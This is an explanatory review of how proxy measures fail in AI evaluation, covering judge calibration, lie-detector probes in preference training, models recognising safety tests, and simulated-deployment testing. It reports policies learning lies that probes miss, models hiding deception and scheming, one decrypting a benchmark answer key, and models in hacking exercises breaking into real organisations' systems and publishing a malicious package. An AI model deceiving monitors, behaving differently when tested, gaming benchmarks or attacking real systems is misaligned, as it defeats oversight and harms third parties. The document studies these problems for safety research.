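standard error ≥ (σ/√n) · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²)
```

Here σ is the smallest noise in the outcome among typical answers, α is 0.9, β is the coverage, and χ² is the divergence between the two policies within the typical region. For the larger model, α/√β is about 2, but Landesberg and Narayan put the total inflation at 24, so most of the inflation must come from the mismatch inside the typical region. The modified prompt had better coverage than the larger model but a higher inflation factor, 61, so passing the 70 percent threshold doesn't guarantee a precise estimate.

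Coverage also shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. In a simulation with exactly known probabilities, it fell from over 80 percent at 25 tokens to under 1 percent at 400 for medium and large changes of policy. In the real experiment, the probabilities were unreliable too. The reseeded model was identical to the base policy, so its raw effective sample size should have been 100 percent rather than 26. Landesberg and Narayan can't say how much of the failure came from each problem.

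The proposed solution is to run the new policy and judge its fresh answers, which is cheap because only the labels are expensive. Using the fresh answers alone gave 94.4 percent ranking accuracy. Adding the old logs, with an estimator designed to combine the two, gave 94.1 percent.

### What a pass licenses

If a policy passes the audit, the labels did not reveal a nonzero mean residual. How much that is worth depends on how many labels there were. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs

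```
n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.3 / 0.05)² ≈ 280 labels
```

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. With the same spread, an audit of 50 labels can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.12 or more, and an audit of 200 labels can detect shifts of about 0.06 or more. Correcting for tests on four policies, as they did, raises the number of labels needed to detect a shift of 0.05 to about 400 per policy. A small audit is easier to pass than a large one, so a team should report the confidence interval as well as the verdict. Before claiming that the judge is off by less than 0.05, the team should check that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

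The audit provides little evidence about rare severe harm. If none of 280 labelled answers is severely harmful, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, since at that rate a sample of 280 would contain no such answers about 6 percent of the time (0.99²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.06). The mean residual is even less sensitive. If the judge gives full marks to one disastrous answer in every 1,000, the mean shifts by only 0.001, and detecting that shift would take about 700,000 labels.

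The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. If the judge underrates 90 percent of answers by 0.02 and overrates the other 10 percent by 0.18, the policy passes, although the overrated answers may be the dangerous ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range. Detecting a shift of 0.05 in every tenth would take about 2,800 labels.

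In the Chatbot Arena experiment, Y came from GPT-5 and was therefore itself a proxy. GPT-5 and the judge received the same grading prompt, so a pass means that the cheaper model agreed on average with the more expensive one. If both overrate flattering answers by the same amount, the residual is zero and the audit can't detect the shared bias. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the label reflects what people value, and treat the choice of label as a governance question outside their method. They expect teams to use human raters or business outcomes in practice.

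The policies in both experiments were off-the-shelf models that differed in size, seed or system prompt, and none had been trained against the judge. The unhelpful policy was told to give bad answers, not to find answers that the judge overrates, so the experiments don't show how large the residual becomes when a policy is optimized to exploit the judge's errors. The audit should still work in principle, because it uses labels on the new policy's own answers and needs no assumption about how the policy arose. But each training checkpoint is a new policy, so auditing 20 checkpoints with 280 labels each would take 5,600 labels. If the team trains on those labels, it needs different ones for the next audit.

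### Moving a calibration to new data

Changing the mix of good and bad answers can also break a calibration. Landesberg and Narayan compared their calibration method with an older correction for yes-or-no scores. The older correction assumes label shift, which means the judge's error rates on good and on bad cases stay the same however common each is. When they calibrated on data with 30 percent positive cases and tested on data with about 51 percent, their method was off by 0.14, while the older one was nearly unbiased. When the two mixes matched, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032.

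Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well a judge's calibration transfers between tasks such as arithmetic, summarization and coding. They also proved a calibration counterpart to Garg and colleagues' result. Without further assumptions, any method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data will be off by at least a quarter on some target.

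Across 1,176 transfers with 13 judges, a simple recalibration on 16 labels from the target task had a harm rate of 9 percent, compared with 34 percent for a calibration fitted on the source task. Using labels to prove that an old calibration had failed was much less efficient, as the certificate of failure had a power of only 13 percent even with 1,024 labels. The judges were mostly small models and each task had only 40 questions, so the exact rates may not generalise.

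Other researchers use conformal prediction to attach an interval to each estimate, with a margin set by the size of past errors. If 90 percent of past errors were below 0.2, the 90 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.2. This works when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applied margins set on one collection of human preferences to two others. Intervals meant to cover 90 percent of cases covered 71.2 and 82.4 percent, although the calibrated estimates were almost as accurate as before. Resetting the margins with labels from the two new collections raised coverage to 94.0 and 94.6 percent.

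Reweighting can restore the intervals' coverage without target labels if the relation between inputs and errors hasn't changed. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), a study of models that predict a robot's movements, a controlled shift cut coverage from 90.2 to 55.0 percent, and reweighting raised it by 35.9 points, to about 91 percent. The intervals grew wider because fewer of the old cases were relevant.

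Reweighting is harder for text, because texts vary so much that the old and new distributions barely overlap. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) therefore reduces each input to a structured summary, Z, of the features that explain the judge's errors, and reweights on Z alone. In its tests, the coverage of the resulting intervals was closer to the target than with other methods when the model, response policy or topic changed. The method requires Z to be S-admissible on a selection diagram, so Z must contain every feature that both affects the judge's error and changes with the policy. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses these intervals during training, where each update moves the policy further from the calibration data.

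*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) handles a change in both the raters and the content. It combines a model that predicts human ratings with a model that reweights the old ratings, and the estimate is valid if either model is good enough. But the method assumes that the same kind of rater would give the same content the same rating in both settings, which means that no S node points at Y on a selection diagram. An audit with fresh labels doesn't need this assumption and can reveal when it fails.

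### Replacing the judge

Developers also replace the judge, which adds S → M to the diagram. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, argues that a validation applies to the complete instrument: the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. Changing any of them may change what a score means.

Newer or larger judges aren't reliably better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human judgements. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a robust improvement, raising accuracy from 46 to 62 percent on a set of adversarial comparisons. On another set, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9 percent against 77.9. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference.

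Better judges were less biased, but some bias remained. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32 percent of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in 14.7 percent. A majority vote among repeated samples from one judge hardly helped, because the samples made the same mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3 percent with one vote to 48.2 percent with five.

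Replacing the judge is easier to correct for than changing the policy. The old answers and their labels are still valid, so a team can score those answers with the new judge and refit f without collecting new labels, provided it kept the answers as well as the scores. The team still needs labels on the answers of a policy trained against the old judge.

### Language models in place of human participants

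Some organisations want to use language models in place of people in A/B tests. The treatment A might be a new headline, M a simulated reader's response and Y a real reader's response. The Spotify paper *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) gives two conditions under which calibrated simulations give the treatment's correct effect on people. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's criterion applied among people with the same recorded features. The second, comparability, means the relation between M and Y is the same in the human data used for calibration and in the simulated experiment.

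Surrogacy is hard to satisfy here. No real reader sees the simulated response M, so the headline A affects Y and M separately, rather than affecting Y through M. Surrogacy can hold only if M reflects everything about the headline that matters to people.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments. The raw simulated responses recovered only 39 percent of the human effect, and a flexible calibration on human data removed the shortfall. They also found that one random response per person can be too noisy for calibration. In a simulation with deliberately large noise and a true effect of 0.30, calibrating on one response per person gave an estimate of about 0.02, while averaging 200 responses gave about 0.28.

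They test surrogacy with the mean residual in each arm of an experiment, much as Landesberg and Narayan do for each policy. The test can refute surrogacy for past treatments but can't establish it for a new one. They also bound the error from imperfect overlap between the simulated and human samples. If outcomes range from −1 to 1 and the two samples differ by a total variation distance of 0.1 in each arm, the estimated effect could be off by 0.4, which is larger than most effects that people use A/B tests to detect. They conclude that new interventions still need human data.

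Companies that run many experiments can repeatedly check a proxy against the real outcome, as medicine does across drug trials. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that checks whether the labelled sample is representative and whether the proxy is accurate for individual cases, gives the right aggregate answer, and has a stable relation to the outcome across settings. In one case, Meta validated a proxy for a long-term outcome across 22 experiments. Of the six applications detailed in the paper, four led to a proxy that Meta used. In the other two, every candidate proxy failed, which stopped Meta from using a personalization model trained on biased outcomes.

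## Lie detectors used in training

A language-model judge is given only the text of an answer, whereas a probe uses the activity inside a neural network, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a text. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To build a lie detector, researchers fit the weights on texts they have labelled as truthful or deceptive. The score M then stands in for Y, whether the answer deceives the user.

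The team has to choose which network to read. This selection diagram, drawn here for illustration, shows why the choice matters:

```
X → A            the policy answers the prompt
X → M, A → M     a network processes both, and the probe scores its activity
X → Y, A → Y     the answer deceives the user or doesn't
S → A            training changes the answers
S → M            only if the probe reads the network that is being trained
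```

If the probe reads a separate, frozen network, the same prompt and answer get the same score before and after training, as they would from a toxicity classifier, so the only change to worry about is S → A. If the probe reads the network being trained, training can also change the activations that a given text produces, and the probe's old weights may no longer fit them.

A frozen network computes its activity from the text alone, so it can't reveal anything the new policy has learned but leaves out of its answers.

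### The DolusChat experiment

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with a lie detector makes a language model honest or only makes its lies harder to detect. They used leading language models to write DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples. Each has background information for an assistant, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that the background contradicts. In one example, the background states that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and in the deceptive answer the assistant tells an executive that nothing unusual has happened.

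The experiment had four steps:

1. Fit a probe on 5 percent of the examples, using their true labels. The probe read the middle layer of the original model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, before any of the training below.
2. Score the remaining answers and flag those above a cut-off.
3. Simulate the labelling. An expensive labeller, who prefers the truth, reviews flagged answers. A cheap labeller, who prefers the lie, handles the rest. An unflagged lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an unflagged lie beats the truth 73 percent of the time and a flagged lie beats it 12 percent of the time.
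4. Train a policy on these preferences.

The probe always read the original model, so S doesn't point at M here. The probe also affected the policy only through the labels.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the policy learns directly from the labelled pairs without generating its own answers.

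### Accuracy, regularisation and exploration

Three of the trained policies show how widely the results varied. GPT-4o judged which of their answers were lies.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Trained policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 percent | 8 percent |
| GRPO | 57 percent | 93 percent |
| DPO | 82 percent | 15 percent |

With GRPO, the share of the policy's answers that were deceptive jumped to more than 85 percent when the probe caught fewer than about three quarters of the lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the probe got worse, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of accuracy.

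A reward model that couldn't distinguish missed lies from caught ones would have favoured the truth whenever the probe caught more than about 38 percent of lies, because the truth would then have won most comparisons. GRPO policies turned deceptive at a much higher catch rate, so the labels alone don't explain the result. The reward model had probably learned which lies the probe tended to miss, and GRPO gave the policy many chances to find responses that scored well. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model, which generally led to more deception at the same probe accuracy.

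The effect of the KL penalty depended on how many lies the probe caught. With a probe that caught about 70 percent, around 90 percent of a GRPO policy's answers were undetected lies when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05, and the rate fell towards zero as β increased. β mattered much less with a probe that caught about 90 percent. That probe misses only 100 of every 1,000 lies, compared with 300 for the weaker one, so the reward model has fewer undetected lies to learn from.

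A team that reused the training probe to check the finished model would have missed nearly all of the deceptive GRPO policy's lies, because they scored below the cut-off. Many still scored higher than honest answers usually do, so a lower cut-off would have caught some of them but raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a lie detector is safest when the probe catches over 90 percent of lies on the relevant data, the training method explores little, and a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model known to be honest. These findings come from one dataset, with simulated labellers and the same kind of prompts throughout. GPT-4o also disagreed with human labels in 9 percent of cases, so when the measured rate is 8 percent, the true rate could be much lower or somewhat higher.

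### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave worried that the method might fail on larger models, whose reward models could learn the probe's blind spots from fewer examples. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every policy ended at about the same KL divergence from its reference model.

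The basic finding held up, and larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a probe that caught 99 percent of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34 percent of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest. The trend was robust only for probes that caught at least 80 percent of lies, and the team could do only a few runs at the largest size.

To compare runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if it scored below a fixed cut-off of 0.999, so the 14 percent doesn't measure how many lies would have passed the probe used in training. In the 2025 study, that cut-off caught only about 80 percent of lies.

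Part of the improvement also came from the models' starting point. With the less accurate probes, larger reward models more reliably scored undetected lies above honest answers, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. But the larger reference models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty kept the trained policies near them. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, the reference model's deception rate and the reward model's preference for lies predicted the final deception rate about equally well. A team whose reference model lies frequently before training shouldn't expect the same result.

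### Probes on unfamiliar text

Changing the data hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model's size. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted probes on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements of fact. The figures in the table come from their summary of the work and show the share of honest answers that each probe wrongly flagged when it caught 90 percent of lies.

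| Probe fitted on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3 percent | 1.9 percent |
| MASK | 3.7 percent | 43 to 67 percent |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14 percent | not given |

The trained policies were about as honest as with the original probe, but checking the flagged answers would cost far more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are lies and the probe catches 45 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, the expensive labeller reviews 48 answers. At 14 percent it reviews 178, and at 67 percent it reviews 682, which defeats the purpose of the probe.

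Even this comparison makes the transferred probes look better than they would in practice, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used labels from the fine-tuning data to set each cut-off to catch a chosen share of the lies. A team without such labels wouldn't know where to put the cut-off, and might also miss many lies.

Changing who wrote the answers caused a similar problem. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on text it had generated itself, but kept a probe fitted on DolusChat's ready-made answers. At its most sensitive settings, the probe flagged more than half of the honest answers. Refitting it on the model's own text mostly fixed this. The shift occurred before any reinforcement learning, so a probe can need new labels even if the policy hasn't been optimised against it.

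A cheaper version of the method drops the labeller and penalises every answer the probe flags. It produced about as little deception as the full version, even in a test where the probe wrongly flagged up to half of the honest answers. But the researchers didn't measure how the training affected the model's other abilities, and penalising that many honest answers could make a model less useful without making it less honest.

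### Why a readable concept may not transfer

A probe's accuracy shows that a concept can be read from a network's activity on certain data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than this. They sort claims by the evidence required: observing that two things go together, changing one to see whether the other changes, or working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A probe provides only the first kind of evidence. If a probe on one layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer needn't be where the model decides to refuse. An earlier layer may represent some other concept that affects both the probed layer's activity and the refusal.

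A lie detector could also be accurate on a dataset without detecting lies. Suppose the truthful answers in a dataset usually admit an embarrassing fact and the deceptive ones leave it out. A probe that detected only whether an answer contained an admission would be very accurate on that dataset, but it would flag honest answers to ordinary questions, where there is nothing to admit. Nobody has shown that the DolusChat probes work this way, but high accuracy on DolusChat can't rule it out.

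Editing the activity and watching the model's behaviour gives stronger evidence, because it can show that the activity affects that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that this evidence still applies only to the conditions tested, and they treat extending it to new conditions as a problem of transportability. For example, an edit that makes a model refuse on one set of prompts may do nothing on a new type of jailbreak.

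In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a more practical approach. It has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems, with regular empirical feedback on progress. Joshi and colleagues regard causal analysis as a complement to this approach, since success on a measurable task doesn't by itself show where else a method will work. The Qwen results support their view. A probe fitted on DolusChat separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, so the model's activations did contain a usable signal, but the probe fitted on MASK picked up something that matched that signal poorly.

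### Filtering finished models or training them

Researchers disagree about whether to train on a score like this. The alternative is to use the detector only to test finished models and discard those that fail. As with the polished answers, training on a fixed score may change what the score means, while selecting on it does not.

Let Y = 1 mean that a finished model is honest. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is honest after it passes are

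```
odds(Y=1 | pass) = odds(Y=1) × P(pass | Y=1) / P(pass | Y=0)
```

Training on the detector can raise the odds of getting an honest model, but it can also make deceptive models as likely to pass as honest ones, so that passing is no longer evidence of honesty. In an invented example, half of all training runs produce an honest model. Honest models pass 90 percent of the time and deceptive ones 10 percent.

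| Use of the detector | Honest before the test | Honest among models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| Train, with a modest benefit | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Train, with a large benefit | 95 percent | 95 percent |

In both training rows, every model passes.

The best argument for filtering is that when a model fails, the team learns that something in its training methods produces deception and can look for the cause. If the team trains on the detector instead, the model may pass whether or not the deception has been fixed. The GRPO policy that lied in 93 percent of its answers is an extreme example. Filtering still requires some discipline, because a team that keeps adjusting its methods until a model passes is slowly training on the detector by hand.

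Supporters of training with the detector can reply that a filter only chooses among the models a team knows how to make. If 1 run in 100 produced an honest model, the team in the example would need about nine runs to get a pass, and the model that passed would have only an 8 percent chance of being honest. Real runs would probably do worse, since they share data, methods and staff, and one failure makes the next more likely. Leaving the detector out of training also doesn't remove the pressure to deceive, because cheap labellers who can't spot lies reward them. In the DolusChat experiments, an accurate probe with a strong penalty counteracted much of that reward.

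The choice therefore depends on how much training on the detector improves the model, weighed against how much it weakens the test. A team can't measure either with the detector it trained on. Cundy and Gleave recommend a separate monitor that is not used in training, but if the team fits it to the same labelled examples, it may share the first probe's blind spots. Fresh labels on the new policy's answers are safer. They were easy to get in DolusChat because anyone who reads the background can identify the lie. For the same reason, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor that reads the text would do better there than a probe. Neither study tested lies about information that only the model has, where probes would be most useful.

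Both studies also kept the probe out of the reinforcement-learning loop. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which using a probe's score directly as a penalty led models to obscure their deception, unless the KL penalty was strong enough or the probe penalty had a suitable weight.

### Internal monitors in late 2026

Developers have a growing reason to examine their models' internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

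Some of the newer tools produce descriptions instead of a single score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to turn another model's activations into text and a second to reconstruct the activations from that text. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is itself a proxy, and does not directly require the text to describe the activations faithfully. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

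The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on models' internal activity, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

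## Safety tests that a model can tell from deployment

A behavioural safety test puts a finished model in staged situations and counts how often it behaves badly. The developer then releases the same model. In most of the earlier cases the policy changed, but here only the situations change. If the model can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in each.

Let X be the situation, including any cues that it is staged, Z the model's belief that it is in a test, A its behaviour, and Y whether that behaviour is bad. The safety proxy M is the average of Y over the test cases. "Belief" means only an internal state that responds to the cues and affects behaviour. This selection diagram is drawn here for illustration:

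```
S → X            a test supplies different situations from real use
X → Z            cues in the situation affect the model's belief
X → A, Z → A     the task and the belief both affect behaviour
X → Y, A → Y     whether behaviour is bad depends on the situation
```

Suppose a model behaves badly in 0.1 percent of the cases it classifies as tests and in 2 percent of all other cases.

| | Test | Deployment |
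|---|---|---|
| Cases where the model believes it is in a test | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| Bad behaviour in those cases | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Bad behaviour in the other cases | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Bad behaviour overall | 0.29 percent | 1.9 percent |

The test finds less than a sixth of the real rate. Reweighting by belief corrects this:

```
P*(y) = Σ_z P(y | z) P*(z) = 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019
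```

To use the formula, the team has to measure whether the model believes it is being tested, and the model's output may not be enough to show this. Suppose the output mentions a test in only a third of the cases where the model believes it is in one. The test cases without a mention then include both cases the model believed were tests and cases it believed were real, and 0.37 percent of them contain bad behaviour. Reweighting by these mentions gives an estimated deployment rate of about 0.37 percent, which is hardly better than the raw test result.

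Belief must also be S-admissible. Conditioning on the model's belief, Z, blocks the path S → X → Z → A → Y but leaves S → X → A → Y and S → X → Y open. These open paths matter because testers often stage unusually tempting situations. If test situations were ten times as likely as ordinary ones to produce bad behaviour, whichever belief the model held, the true rate of bad behaviour in deployment would be 0.19 percent, and the reweighted estimate would be ten times too high.

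### Why a larger test may not help

In the example, the test is informative about deployment only because the model mistakes a tenth of the test cases for deployment. Each of those cases needs a weight of 9.5, so 1,000 test cases give about as much information as 110 cases from deployment. If the model recognised 99 percent of tests, 1,000 test cases would give about as much information as 11.

If the model recognised every test, coverage would fail completely. The team would learn the 0.1 percent rate very precisely but learn nothing about the rate on inputs that show the model no sign of a test. The deployment rate could be anything from 0.005 to 95 percent, and a million more test cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. The team needs a different kind of case, or an assumption about how the model behaves on those inputs.

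### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each record was. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

The measurement depends on who wrote the transcript and which question the model is asked. Every model rated real-use transcripts written by Claude models as more convincing than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity explained about 11 percent of the variance in the scores. A question that drew out one model's ability could leave another model near chance.

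These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was answering.

Models sometimes mention unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in a growing share of test transcripts over training, from 20 to 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 and newer models also reasoned more about how a task is graded or overseen as capabilities training went on. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this metagaming. It appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests, and is close to the reward-seeking that Apollo measured in o3.

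Internal activity suggests that models recognise tests more often than they say so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures from natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. Signs of test recognition appeared in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, in 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had opted to share. The autoencoders can invent details, so the rates are approximate, but the difference between tests and real use is large.

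In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open models can tell tests from deployment. They built a probe from pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, then checked whether it could separate ordinary chat messages from questions in the honesty dataset MASK. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 for every model. But chat messages and benchmark questions differ in many ways, so the probe may partly detect style.

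The probe hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test. Its rank correlation with a language-model judge's scores stayed below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did just as well.

The judge's scores also varied with the scale it used. On a scale from 0 to 3, it rated about 3 to 6 percent of outputs from the fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3 as showing some sign of awareness. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave 57 to 67 percent of outputs a score above zero. A team would get very different answers depending on which of these measurements it used for reweighting.

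### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from the 2025 anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers trained models not to scheme, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative, and then measured covert actions, such as concealing information, in staged scenarios. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the training reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of their situation.

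To find out whether awareness contributed to the improvement, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less common when they inserted it.

Training can appear to reduce bad behaviour when it only makes a model better at recognising tests. Suppose training raises the share of tests that the invented model recognises from 50 to 90 percent and changes nothing else. The rate of bad behaviour measured in tests falls from 1.05 to 0.29 percent, while the rate in deployment stays at 1.9 percent.

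Heidari and colleagues report that the same study also found a large increase in awareness of being tested after capabilities-focused reinforcement learning without any anti-scheming training. Tests may therefore become easier to recognise as developers make models more capable, even if nobody trains against the tests.

Heidari and colleagues summarise other experiments, which give mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared answers with and without statements that the model was being tested, and inserted such statements into the reasoning of open models. The statements had little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. After Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents describing how evaluations are designed, the models scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.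 Removing statements about tests from a model's reasoning would therefore not fully solve the problem.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, which found that how well models recognise tests varies independently of whether they act on that recognition. A model with an AUC of 0.89 at spotting tests may behave the same way in tests and deployment. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows how the model acts in a test that it believes is deployment, provided that the adjustment changes that belief and nothing else that matters.

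Capability tests can also be distorted when a model recognizes them. Heidari and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, after ordinary searches had failed, worked out that it was answering questions from the web-research benchmark BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed in another 16 attempts across 1,266 problems, so the effect on the overall score was tiny. The consequence was more serious in another case they report, where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

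### Tests built from production traffic

Instead of correcting for the model's belief, a team can test the model on real situations, which weakens the arrow S → X. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI has tried this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
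2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and measure the rate of each known kind with fixed grader prompts.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. To see whether the simulated conversations looked like tests, the researchers compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in three settings:

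| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4 percent | 5.1 percent | 99.99 percent |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 percent | 0.007 percent | 27 percent |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12 percent | 0.076 percent | 62 percent |

Ordinary capability tests were also easy to spot, at 98.9 percent or more. Many gave themselves away by their format, such as exam-style questions.

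Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is probably high partly because some types are always much more common than others.

A harder test is whether the simulation predicts each rate better than assuming it will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and the data didn't support the preregistered hypothesis that it would be more accurate overall (p = 0.66). It did better in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11. For comparable changes across releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

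The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the traffic then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

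Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change the outside world. The researchers used a second language model to imitate the tools on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the matching code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, that share rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

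Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. The WildChat predictions were still right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 64 percent of comparisons.

Agreement between prediction and outcome doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same graders measured both. The method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Finding such failures still requires staged tests, which are the ones models recognise most easily.

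### Real systems taken for a simulation

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic initially concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise.

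In September 2026, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and revised this explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that Anthropic had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was told to break into a fictional company and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's live database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

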